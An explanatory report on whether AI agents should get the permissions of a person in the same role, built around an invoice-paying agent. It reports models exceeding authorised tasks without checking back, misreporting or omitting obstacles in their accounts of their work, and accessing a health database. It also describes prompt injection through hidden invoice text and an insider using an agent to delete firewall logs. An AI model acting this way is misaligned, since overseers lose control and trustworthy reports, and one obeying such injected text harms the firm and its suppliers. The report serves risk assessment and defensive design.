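# Should an AI agent get the permissions a person would get? The human-equivalence test and its alternatives

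## Permissions, autonomy and oversight: the terms of the question

AI agents are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools, often over many steps. An organisation that deploys an agent must decide what the agent may do without a person checking. A common approach is to compare the agent with an employee and allow whatever a person in the same role could do unsupervised. This report calls that comparison the "human-equivalence test".

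Suppose a firm lets an accounts clerk pay supplier invoices of up to $5,000 alone but requires a manager to co-sign larger payments. Invoices arrive by email. The clerk checks each one against the purchase order and the delivery note, then enters the payment in the bank's system. The firm now wants an AI agent to do the job and has to decide whether to give it the same permission.

The clerk has the power to make payments, and she is free to make payments of up to $5,000 without asking anyone. The firm could give the agent the same power but require it to get approval for each payment, so the firm has two decisions to make.

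### Permission and autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes AI agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act in an environment. The model is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber-security agencies from five countries list external tools, external data, memory and planning workflows as the parts around the model. For the invoice agent, the tools might be a mailbox reader, a search of the purchase-order database and a function that submits a payment to the bank.

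To pay a supplier $2,300, for example, the model writes a structured request, which the ordinary software around it executes or refuses. The model cannot move the money itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that the surrounding system still has to authorise.

Whether the system should authorise it depends on the agent's permissions. A permission is a technical or organisational grant that lets someone or something perform an action on a resource. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a permission as one particular form of allowed access, so permission to read a file and permission to write to it are separate grants. Technical and organisational permissions can differ. For example, the bank's software might let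 the clerk send $50,000 while the firm's own rule limits her to $5,000.

Autonomy is how far an agent may use its permissions without a person approving or watching. Feng and colleagues treat it as something developers choose, and they give two examples to show how it differs from access. An agent that can call only a calculator, but runs continuously in the background without supervision by a user, has little access and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more access and less autonomy.

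A firm can also set permissions and autonomy separately when an agent handles invoices. It can give the agent the power to pay up to $5,000 but require the clerk to approve each payment before it goes out. The agent then has the same power to pay as the clerk but almost no autonomy, and the firm would only have to remove the approval step to put it in the clerk's position. Or the firm can leave the agent to work through the inbox overnight, preparing draft payments that it has no power to send. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) presents a formal model in which an organisation can constrain permissions, limits, approvals and autonomy separately.

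An agent's capability, meaning what it is able to do, doesn't determine its permissions or its autonomy. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a governance framework from ExxonMobil, compare this to human organisations, where a person who can do a task alone may still have to ask first. They grade autonomy into five levels, as do Feng and colleagues, and such levels are useful when an organisation wants to widen an agent's freedom in steps.

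### Approval, monitoring and audit

If the firm removed the button, it would still have other ways to check on the agent. A person can review an action before it happens (prior approval), during it (live monitoring) or after it (audit). *Careful adoption* recommends building all three into an agent's workflow.

Prior approval, such as the manager's signature on invoices above $5,000, can stop a bad payment before any money leaves. Saltzer and Schroeder explained the general principle, which they called "separation of privilege". If a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. But approval protects only against problems the approver can see. A manager who receives an invoice number and a sum, without the purchase order, may catch an odd amount but will probably miss a wrong supplier.

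An approval can also be out of date by the time the action takes place. In an example from Shajari, a trading order is authorised and queued, but the agent's trading limit shrinks before the order goes out. Software that treats the authorisation as final will execute the order anyway. The same problem can arise with an invoice if the firm cancels the purchase between the approval and the evening's payment run. Someone must also decide which actions need approval, and the agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to do that.

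Live monitoring lets a person see an agent's actions as they happen and interrupt them. It suits work made up of many small steps. If the agent starts paying one supplier repeatedly, a person who misses the first payment may still prevent the rest. Software can help by raising an alarm when the pattern of payments looks unusual, but the person still has to notice in time and have a working way to halt the agent.

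A later audit cannot prevent the payment under review, but it can start a recovery and expose a fault before it repeats. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed a similar idea called compromise recording: an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet does not keep a thief out, but the owner will find the cabinet damaged and know about the theft. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on this idea, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the traces. An audit of an agent therefore needs records that the agent cannot alter. The agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments with no write access to the logs.

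The clerk doesn't need a second signature, but this frees her only from prior approval. Her supervisor may still see the day's payments on a screen, and an accountant may reconcile the bank statement every month. She is "unsupervised" only in the sense that a payment can go out before anyone else has looked at it. If the firm gives the agent "the same permission", it still has to decide who will watch the agent's payments and who will audit them.

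### Least privilege and the size of a mistake

The firm can also limit the harm by granting less access in the first place. The standard rule is least privilege, which gives every user or program only the access its task needs. Its usual source is the 1975 paper, where Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that all programs and users "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer had published almost the same sentence a year earlier in an article on the operating system Multics, but that version covers programs and "every privileged user", not every user (quoted in lecture slides by Seamons, 2017).

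Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. They compared it to the military practice of "need-to-know". They saw a breach of one of their design principles as a sign of potential trouble and a reason to review that part of the design carefully, but they did not regard the principles as absolute.

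Under least privilege, the invoice agent could access the mailbox where invoices arrive but no other mail. It could pay suppliers on an approved list but not add names to the list. Modern forms of the rule also restrict how long access lasts. The job determines these limits, whether a person or a program does it.

Blast radius is the most damage that anyone could do with a given set of permissions. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) estimates it by multiplying scope by severity. Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at the AI company Anthropic, applies the estimate to an agent that helps his colleagues respond to security incidents. The agent could read production logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents. The worst outcome his team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a channel that was already restricted.

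The invoice agent's blast radius is larger than $5,000, because that limit caps each payment but not the number of payments. If the firm's account holds $400,000, the agent could empty it with eighty payments. A daily ceiling of $20,000 would cut the most the firm could lose in a day to a twentieth of the balance, without changing what the agent may do with any single invoice.

The severity of a mistake also depends on whether the firm can undo it. An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects in the time available, with acceptable effort and expense. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. They warn that reversibility depends heavily on the application. Even two payments of the same size can differ in reversibility.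 The firm can cancel either one before the evening run. After that, a regular supplier who was paid twice will normally return the money, but a fraudster will not.

The last of these terms, prompt injection, means instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, which it may follow as if they came from its user. A fraudulent invoice might include a line in white-on-white type telling the reader to treat the purchase-order check as complete and pay at once. The clerk would not see the line, but the agent's model would receive it with the rest of the text. According to Clinton, models are getting better at resisting such attacks, but some still succeed. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way around authorisation. The attacker has no permission to make payments, but uses the hidden line to exploit the agent's permission. Security engineers already had a term, "confused deputy",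 for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

### Whose access the agent uses

Computer systems grant permissions to what Saltzer and Schroeder called principals. A principal is the entity that receives an authorisation, so it is also the unit of accountability. The bank's system records each payment against a principal, and the firm has three main options for which principal to use.

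The agent can work under the user's own credentials, as when the clerk logs in to the bank, starts the agent on her own computer and sits there while it enters payments. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for the digital tokens that software uses to prove its access, provides for both impersonation and delegation. Using the clerk's login amounts to impersonation. Jones explained in a draft of the standard that the impersonator has all the other party's rights in the given context and is "indistinguishable" from that party.

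Clinton holds the person at the keyboard, here the clerk, accountable for the payments, just as for anything else done with her credentials. But the agent has all her rights in the bank's system, including those unrelated to invoices. The bank's log will show her name whether she or the agent made the payment, so the firm needs a separate record to tell them apart.

Alternatively, the firm can give the agent its own account, which engineers call a service account. It can limit that account to the permissions the invoice job needs, and close it without locking any employee out. The log then shows which payments the agent made. But an account cannot be held responsible for anything, and Clinton describes a service account as having no human identity attached. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to give each agent's dedicated identity a named owner and a documented purpose. The owner,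 perhaps the firm's head of accounts, is responsible for the agent's payments.

The remaining option is delegated authority from a user who is not watching. On Monday the clerk authorises the agent to pay the week's invoices on her behalf, and it makes the payments in the bank's system while she is in meetings or on leave, without her seeing any of them. Clinton sees the problem in this arrangement, because accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent acts under a person's identity in systems that the person is not watching. If a payment goes to the wrong supplier, the clerk can say she never approved that payment. The manager who let agents into the payment system and the technician who configured this one also had a part in it.

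The wording of a delegation may not settle what an agent is authorised to do. Surapani and colleagues observe that an instruction such as "triage these tickets" expresses a goal but gives software no boundary it can check. "Pay the week's invoices" likewise sets no list of suppliers, maximum total or expiry time. Microsoft warns that when an organisation has not settled whose identity an agent acts under, its logs may show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the action or whether it was within scope.

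In this case, the person responsible is whoever the firm named beforehand, if it named anyone. The firm could make the clerk responsible for payments to suppliers she has listed, up to a weekly total, and the head of accounts responsible for the agent's other payments. Deploying the agent is a separate decision, and someone else may have accepted the risk of it.

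## The human-equivalence test and the case for it

After the firm chooses whose account its invoice agent will use, it must decide how much the agent may do alone. Under the human-equivalence test, the firm bases this decision on what it already lets a person do. The test's name is only a label for a practice that seems to have no founding text, and people who compare agents with employees follow at least five different rules.

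| Version | Rule | What follows for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | If a person in the role may do something unsupervised, the agent may too. | It may pay up to $5,000 alone, because the clerk may. |
| Necessary | If a person in the role may not do something unsupervised, neither may the agent. | It may not pay more than $5,000 alone. Smaller payments remain an open question. |
| Ceiling | An agent may never do more than the user it acts for. | When it works for the clerk, it has at most her access to the bank's system. |
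| Equal governance | The organisation manages agents by the same procedures as staff. | It gets a login, a manager and regular reviews. The rule sets no payment limit. |
| Equal results | An agent may do a task unsupervised once it errs no more than a person. | It may pay alone once it misdirects no more payments than the clerk does. |

The sufficient and necessary versions both need a comparator, the person the firm compares the agent with. Suppose the clerk has six years' experience, while a new hire in the same job must show every payment to a supervisor for the first three months. If the clerk is the comparator, the sufficient version lets the agent pay up to $5,000 alone. If the new hire is the comparator, the sufficient version doesn't give the agent permission to pay any amount alone, and the necessary version forbids it from doing so.

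The versions can also contradict each other. If the agent were better than the firm's managers at spotting bad invoices above $5,000, it could pay those invoices alone under equal results but not under the necessary version, because the clerk needs a second signature. A careless agent would pass the sufficient version, which doesn't depend on how well the agent does the work, but would fail equal results.

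### Who holds which version

People probably apply the sufficient version of the test more often than they write about it, since anyone who leaves an agent running unattended under their own login is applying it. The nearest written statement is *AI Agents Security*, a post on the developer blog ayende.net, which advises programmers to treat an agent as if it were the user, with the same privileges and view of the system. The agent still has to act through the application's ordinary interface, with its business rules, checks and audit trail. In the post's example, a shop's agent can see one customer's orders and add items to her cart. This is a mild case, because adding items to a cart doesn't commit her to buying them.

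*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic analysis of who should control automated use of online accounts, argues that a person's right to do something in her account is not enough to let her have software do it for her. Automated use can put more load on a platform, weaken the signals it uses to detect fraud, and expose other people's data, and the company that supplies the agent does not bear all of this harm. Zhang and Xu would protect the user's choice only where the agent meets conditions such as auditability, limits on the rate of requests and the user's power to revoke its access. For the invoice agent, the platform is the bank, which agreed to let the clerk enter payments. The bank's fraud checks may depend on a person being at the keyboard, so the firm can't use its own rules for clerks to decide whether the agent may enter payments too.

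Advice based on new employees usually treats human equivalence as a necessary condition for access. Authensor (2025), a vendor of software that restricts agents, calls this the "intern test": if you would not give a new hire these permissions on the first day, the agent has too much access. OAG's *Treat Agents Like Interns, Not Admins* likewise points out that a junior does not get administrator rights on day one. The test works well as a quick check for excessive access. A firm would notice at once, for example, that its invoice agent should not be able to change staff salaries. But passing the test doesn't show that the agent should have the access. OAG's rule for deciding what to grant is to give a junior exactly what the job needs. This is the principle of least privilege, which would apply to software even without the comparison to juniors.

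The ceiling version has clearer institutional support. Guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), gives a rule of thumb that users should not be able to grant an agent greater permissions than their own. Researchers often build this limit into their definitions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a grant to an agent as part of the user's authority, further limited by the organisation's policy. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes that agents act only under a user's delegation and with their own identity, so that an employee's AI assistant could inherit her right to read documents without impersonating her.

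If an agent could do more than its user is allowed to do, the user could get around her own limits by asking the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. A system that checked the insider's permissions would have blocked the deletion.

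The ceiling is harder to apply when an agent serves several people. IMDA notes that current identity systems don't handle agents well when they act for users with different permissions. If both the clerk and the head of accounts send instructions to the invoice agent, the software must track whose instruction led to each payment. An agent that works through the inbox overnight on a service account may have no user whose permissions can set the ceiling. The ceiling limits only access, so the firm must still decide separately how much autonomy to give the agent.

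Equal governance has the best-known advocates. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the Dreamforce conference in 2024 that working with agents would be "a lot more like onboarding an employee than writing software", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. In his keynote at the CES technology fair in January 2025, he said companies would "onboard them just like you onboard an employee", as quoted in Dern's *AI Agents* (2025). He also predicted IT departments would become the HR departments of agents. TelecomTV's *Nvidia CEO ushers in the ‘agentic AI’ era* quotes him as saying they would "maintain, nurture, onboard and improve" agents and provision them for their companies.

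According to Fortune (2025), this onboarding might involve teaching agents the company's vocabulary and culture and showing them examples of the work. A firm could do all of this without deciding which payments an agent may make unsupervised. Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, so Huang has a commercial interest in companies taking on many agents.

Clinton, the Anthropic security executive, writes that agents with their own accounts and multi-day assignments need governing "the way you govern people", by which he means identity, least privilege, monitoring and an insider-risk programme that can respond in minutes. An insider-risk programme deals with harm from people who already have legitimate access. He proposes giving these agents only the permissions each task needs, not those of an employee.

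Others in security make the same comparison. In ITPro's *Agentic AI carries huge implications for security teams*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout advises treating agents like "any third-party tool or internal user." Rasmussen (2026) reports in *AI agents are the new insider threat* that Mrityunjay Gautam, security chief at the grocery company Instacart, wants firms to see agents as "thinking entities" and potential insider threats.

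The bank BNY governs some of its agents this way, including some that do work similar to the invoice agent's. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reports that they have logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews. One type validates payment instructions. According to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*, each instance works within one narrow team so that it can't access too much information.

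Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* reports that validations which once took BNY five or six minutes now clear in under 30 seconds. Microsoft sells AI agents, so its account isn't neutral, but it too describes the agents' scope as deliberately tight, because a misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer. Another BNY agent drafts replies to clients who ask about payments, and a human manager reviews each draft. BNY has given its agents some of the outward features of employment, but it limits what they can do on their own.

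Other banks did not give AI agents full logins. In mid-2025, JPMorgan Chase was among those still working out the right access controls, according to eDiscovery Today's *Digital Employees* (2025).

Equal results has the least explicit support. *The agent is the easy part*, from the consulting firm BCG, comes close when it recommends measuring an agent's performance against the existing human process, along with some separate tests. But a firm can make that comparison without promising to let the agent work alone once it performs as well as people do.

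### The case for the comparison

The test appeals mainly because organisations already know a good deal about trusting people with access. tianpan.co's *When the Intern Deploys an Agent on Day One* (2026) describes how a competent engineering organisation treats a new hire. She first gets commit access to one code repository, read-only access to production logs behind a hardware key, and a directory entry that ties her to a role. She is then allowed to write in a test environment, and gets access to live systems only after some time in the job. The invoice firm's $5,000 limit presumably came from similar experience.

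Audrey Duet of the World Economic Forum argues in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* that onboarding an agent is much like hiring a person. In both cases, Duet writes, the organisation assesses what the newcomer can do, defines what it may do, sets its goals, grants access and decides how closely to supervise it.

This experience, however, is with people. Duet herself adds that an employee brings judgement, caution and "skin in the game", and that an agent has none of these by default. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that existing authorisation methods do not fully account for the scale, speed and behaviour of agents, and gives two-person approval as an example. This method depends on reviewers who know different things and make largely unrelated mistakes, whereas agents trained on similar data are likely to miss the same problems.

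If the clerk and her manager each miss one forged invoice in 20, and their mistakes are independent, a forgery gets past both of them one time in 400. If they are replaced by two agents that also miss one in 20, but always the same ones, a forgery gets past both agents one time in 20, so the second approval adds nothing.

This objection weakens the sufficient version more than it weakens equal governance. Procedures for issuing a login, recording who holds it and closing it do not depend on the holder's character. Dern, who argues that firms cannot manage agents as employees, complains that agents often have no formal offboarding process. That is a reason to extend this part of staff management to them. But the firm chose $5,000 for people who would worry about losing their jobs, and it has no reason yet to think the same figure suits an agent.

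A human baseline also stops a firm from demanding perfection only from machines. If a clerk sends ten payments in 10,000 to the wrong supplier and the agent would send five, a firm that rejects the agent for making mistakes will end up with more mistakes. IMDA accepts that some risk always remains after safeguards and asks organisations to judge whether that risk is tolerable.

Error counts can mislead, though, because they don't show how the errors are distributed. The clerk's ten mistakes probably have several causes and come weeks apart, so the firm can learn from the early ones. The agent's five might all come from one hidden instruction that a fraudster found effective and reused the same night. An agent's average on ordinary invoices is weak evidence of how it would perform against someone who chooses invoices to defeat it. Even perfect evidence of its performance would support only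 the equal-results version of the test. The clerk's permission is not evidence of the agent's error rate, so fairness to machines is no reason to give the agent the same permissions.

The test is also easy to apply, at least at first. A manager who knows nothing about language models can still ask what a new hire may do. The ceiling can also be convenient for software. *Overlaying Governance* points out that an assistant can inherit an employee's document rights without the organisation rebuilding its policy.

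The difficulty is choosing which person to compare the agent with. An agent might read invoices in 40 languages, which no clerk at the firm can do, but fall for a trick that would not fool a trainee. It is hard to say whether such an agent is more like a new hire or an expert, and whoever wants it to have more access can pick the more flattering comparison.

A human comparator that fits an agent today may not fit after its model is updated. In November 2025, Clinton's team moved its incident-response agent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. For the first time, the agent found the cause of a fault, saw that no person had arrived yet, and asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production. A firm that had compared the old agent with a cautious junior analyst would have needed to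 reconsider that comparison. Clinton concludes that teams should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on beliefs about what the current model can do.

Comparing an agent with a person in a role may be too coarse a way to set its permissions. Surapani and colleagues argue for authorising each action separately instead of extending broad trust in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives a reason for this: access to a document does not necessarily include authority to send it to someone else. A clerk who may read a supplier's contract will usually understand that she should not forward it to a competitor, but an agent needs separate authorisation for reading it and for sending it.

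The last argument is about accountability. A firm that treats an agent as a member of staff assigns it a manager, who answers for its work. BNY's arrangement has this advantage over an automated process that nobody is responsible for.

But calling an agent an employee may also make it easier to blame. Inesa Dagyte, head of information security at the data company Oxylabs, told ITPro that unattended agents can create an "accountability black hole", in which people escape the consequences by blaming a machine that cannot bear responsibility. The named manager is also not always the person who could have prevented the harm. *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, an early paper from OpenAI, discusses an agent that mistakenly buys a plane ticket. The company that deployed the agent could have required approval, the user could have declined to delegate purchasing, and the airline could have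 insisted on human consent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that when several agents share a task such as approving payments, it is difficult to tell which component or design choice caused an error.

A firm therefore has to decide who is responsible for what, and it can do this just as well for a service account. Thinking of the agent as staff may usefully remind the firm to appoint someone, but the firm can still grant the agent the clerk's permissions and forget to do so.

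### Where the test refuses too much

The necessary version forbids some things that organisations have good reason to allow. For example, a company's spam filter reads every employee's mail. No employee may routinely do that, so the necessary version would require the company to switch the filter off.

An ordinary spam filter is not an AI agent, as a defender of the test could point out, because it sorts messages without planning steps or choosing tools. But the company could replace it with an agent built on a language model, which looks up the sender and checks the links before deciding where a message belongs. This agent would need the same access to every mailbox, so the necessary version of the test would forbid it too.

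Companies stop employees from reading each other's mail because people remember what they read and may repeat it or use it. A filter that reads everyone's mail, but can only move messages to a junk folder and keeps no searchable copies, does not create this problem. It can still do harm, such as hiding a supplier's invoice until the payment is late. But the supplier will ask about the money, and a clerk can find the invoice in the junk folder and move it back.

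The five-country guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate gives examples of overly broad permissions, including an email assistant that can write to any inbox and a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user making the request. The calendar bot may have less access than the spam filter, but it is more worrying because it answers questions, so one employee could use it to find out whom another is meeting. Similarly, the mail-sorting agent's wide reading access would be hard to defend if the company let it send replies, because an outsider could try to use prompt injection to make it forward other people's mail.

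Autopilots are a less straightforward counterexample. Nobody approves an autopilot's continual adjustments to an aircraft's controls, but nobody approves a human pilot's either, so the necessary version of the test allows them if the comparator is a pilot. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that driverless cars must make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, without time to consult a person. Human drivers don't consult anyone then either. These cases count against the intern test, since nobody would hand the controls to an intern, and against requiring prior approval for everything.

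The autopilot becomes a harder case if the person it is compared with has to resemble it. Someone who could hold a height and heading perfectly but could not talk to air traffic control or recognise smoke in the cabin would never get a pilot's licence. An autopilot with those gaps is acceptable because it has a narrow job that engineers can test at length, and because the crew watches the instruments and can disconnect it.

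Imagining a person with all of the machine's restrictions might save the necessary version of the test, but it would make the comparison redundant. A company might let someone read all its mail if she forgot each message at once and could only put it in a folder. The restrictions make this access acceptable, so the company could have asked about them directly.

An employee at the invoice firm might commit a common fraud by inventing a supplier and having its payments sent to her own bank account. Catching this requires comparing suppliers' account numbers with those on the payroll, which the clerk is not allowed to see. The firm could reasonably let an agent read both lists if the agent can only send matches to the head of accounts. It should not give the payroll to the agent that reads invoices from strangers and makes payments.

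## How the test is used when an organisation accepts the risk of a deployment

Some risk will remain after the safeguards are in place, whatever permissions the firm gives its invoice agent. Risk acceptance means that someone with the authority to do so decides to go ahead despite this residual risk. The manager making that decision often compares the agent to a person, because they are already responsible for a clerk who does the same work.

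### The steps of a risk acceptance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a standard procedure for federal agencies in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The procedure covers all kinds of computer systems, and private firms can use it too. A senior "authorizing official" reviews a package of evidence, determines the risk, chooses a response and decides whether the system may operate. An earlier draft of the framework made this official's explicit acceptance of risk the last step before a system goes into operation.

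The firm would start by describing how it would use the agent. Clinton's team at Anthropic asks what untrusted content an agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could do, and whether the company can distinguish the agent's actions from a user's. If an agent reads nothing that an attacker could have written, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero. His incident-response agent met this condition because it read only the company's own logs and chat. Strangers write much of what the invoice agent reads, so it does not meet the condition.

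Next, the firm estimates how much harm could occur and how likely it is. Suppose it pays 10,000 invoices a year, averaging $400 each. If the agent sends five of these payments to the wrong supplier, it misdirects about $2,000 a year, and most suppliers will return the money. Fraud could cost far more because, without further safeguards, one hidden instruction could empty the firm's $400,000 account. If the firm puts the chance of this at one in 20 per year, the expected loss is $20,000 a year, ten times the loss from ordinary mistakes. But the one in 20 is a guess. If the true figure is one in 100, the expected loss is $4,000, and if it is one in five, it is $80,000. The record should show this range so that the person signing knows how uncertain the estimate is.

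The firm then adds safeguards, such as restricting payments to a list of approved suppliers that the agent cannot edit and capping the total at $20,000 a day. Even with the cap, the agent could empty the account over 20 working days if nobody looks at the payments until the monthly reconciliation. If the head of accounts checks the payments every working morning, a fraud can run for only one day and the firm can lose at most $20,000.

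One residual risk is that a dishonest supplier already on the list could hide an instruction in an invoice and collect up to $20,000 before the morning check. The firm should also state what it doesn't know. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, OpenAI added a statement that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Likewise, a three-month trial without mistakes doesn't establish that an invoice agent is reliable across settings.

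Finally, the finance director decides what to do about the residual risk. The Art of Service's *RMF Authorize Step*, a commercial summary of NIST's procedure, lists the options as accepting, avoiding, mitigating, sharing or transferring it. She might accept the possible $20,000 loss because the agent saves more than that in staff time. She might also reduce it by halving the daily cap, or transfer some of it to an insurer. If the risk is still more than the firm can bear, she should refuse the deployment.

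### Who signs, and what they sign

Under NIST's guidance, an authorizing official may have a deputy prepare the whole case but must make the decision personally. Clinton also reserves risk acceptance for people with the authority to do it, even though his company's compliance teams use agents for some of their work, such as reading suppliers' security questionnaires.

The person who accepts the risk should usually be whoever runs the business activity, not whoever runs the software. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, says the business leader who approved a use should be responsible for its outcome. He says the head of security should be responsible for the guardrails, which include what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. At the invoice firm, the finance director should sign.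 The technician who configured the agent can explain the safeguards but has no authority to put $20,000 of the firm's money at risk. The company that sold the agent can't accept the risk on the firm's behalf either.

The evidence package is meant to support what NIST calls a "credible, risk-based decision". It contains the security plan, the results of testing the safeguards, a plan for fixing known weaknesses and a summary for the official. The decision document adds the conditions of the approval and the date or event that will trigger its review. A small firm could put all of this on one page. NIST's catalogue of security controls, in the version that ATO Pathways reproduces, requires the official to authorise a system before it begins operating and the organisation to update authorisations at a set frequency.

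### The clerk as a baseline and as a shortcut

In this procedure, the human comparison can serve as a baseline for judging the estimate. The clerk misdirects ten payments in 10,000, or about $4,000 a year, and the firm has accepted this loss. If the agent is estimated to misdirect $2,000 a year, the finance director can say that it is no worse than the clerk in this respect. The comparison helps because it is hard to say in the abstract how much misdirected money is too much.

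This baseline needs some care, however, because the firm may never have decided that $4,000 was acceptable; perhaps nobody had added it up. It also matters whether "no worse" means per payment or per year. Suppose the agent is so cheap to run that the firm starts processing invoices for three sister companies, and its volume rises to 40,000 payments a year. The agent still makes half as many mistakes per payment as the clerk, but it now misdirects $8,000 a year, twice as much as she did.

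The manager can also use the comparison as a shortcut in place of the estimate. The manager reasons that the clerk may pay up to $5,000 alone, so the agent may too, and signs the acceptance. This applies the sufficient version of the human-equivalence test to a risk decision. The table shows a short acceptance record for the invoice agent, filled in both ways.

| Entry | Clerk as baseline | Clerk as shortcut |
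|---|---|---|
| Use | Pays invoices up to $5,000 to listed suppliers; reads email from strangers | Pays invoices up to $5,000, as the clerk does |
| Ordinary mistakes | About $2,000 a year, against $4,000 for the clerk | Assumed equal to the clerk's |
| Fraud by hidden instruction | One chance in 20 per year (a guess); up to $400,000 without further safeguards | Blank |
| Safeguards | Supplier list the agent cannot edit; $20,000 daily cap; check every working morning | $5,000 limit per payment |
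| Residual risk | Up to $20,000 lost to a dishonest listed supplier | "Same as for a clerk" |
| Harm to outsiders | Late payment; exposure of suppliers' bank details | Blank |
| Decision | Finance director accepts for six months, or until the model changes | Head of accounts accepts |

The most expensive omission is the fraud entry. White-on-white text doesn't fool the clerk, so a manager who thinks only about the clerk has no reason to consider it. Without that entry, nobody sees the need for a daily cap, so the manager signs off on a possible loss of $400,000 while believing the limit is $5,000.

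A manager who takes the shortcut of writing "same as for a clerk" also gives the firm no estimate to check later. If the agent misdirects eight payments in its first year, the finance director who used the baseline can see that her estimate of five was too low. If the agent's developer updates the model, she knows which figures to test again.

The shortcut takes only a minute, and many deployments don't need much more. If an agent only drafts replies that the clerk reads before sending, a detailed estimate could cost more than any likely mistake. But this deployment is acceptable because little can go wrong, and the manager can write that down just as quickly. Clinton's published assessment of his incident-response agent consists of four short answers, none of which compares the agent with an employee.

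### Risks to people who never agreed

The invoice firm may risk its own $20,000, because its owners gain from cheaper bookkeeping and would bear the loss. A supplier gets none of the savings, but a late payment might leave it unable to pay its own staff, and a leak of its bank details could help a fraudster impersonate it. The finance director can't accept these risks for the supplier, because the supplier never gave her that authority. Insurance doesn't solve this problem if the policy compensates only the firm.

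Suppliers already know that customers sometimes pay late through mistakes like the clerk's, and they allow for it in their prices or keep some cash in reserve. This is a good argument for a human baseline, and it may be even stronger here than for the firm's own losses. If the agent pays late less often than the clerk did, suppliers as a group are better off. But the argument covers only the kinds of harm that suppliers have come to expect. They have had no chance to allow for a hidden instruction that makes an agent send every supplier's bank details to a stranger in one night. The firm could keep those details out of the agent's reach, or at least tell suppliers about the agent and promise to compensate them.

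AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale, since their customers and many other people bear the consequences if a model misbehaves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to the user.

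Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. It also describes OpenAI's trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised action. A manager who thinks of an agent as an employee might see only the benefits of persistence. According to the press accounts, OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, which had shown less deceptive behaviour, and with the company's own standard for release, but not with a human worker.

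Jain also said that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. It makes sense to demand more when other people will bear the risk, but a model kept in-house can also put outsiders at risk without giving them a say. For example, Rai notes that an experimental OpenAI model had accessed an Australian health system's database.

OpenAI's refusal applied to one version of the model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports on its work. OpenAI therefore released the model with a residual risk that it had identified and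 published.

A customer still has to make its own decision about that risk. If the invoice firm moved its agent to the new model, the agent might report that it had finished the week's invoices but not mention that three had no matching purchase order. The firm could have the ordinary software around the agent count the unmatched invoices, instead of relying on the agent's report.

### Many small acceptances

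The combined risk may be too high even if each acceptance is sensible. Suppose a company runs twelve agents, and a different manager has accepted a 2% yearly chance of a serious incident for each one, but no manager has accepted the combined risk. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 22%. If all twelve agents run on the same model and share a weakness, the chance of any incident may be lower, but one attack could hit all twelve at once.

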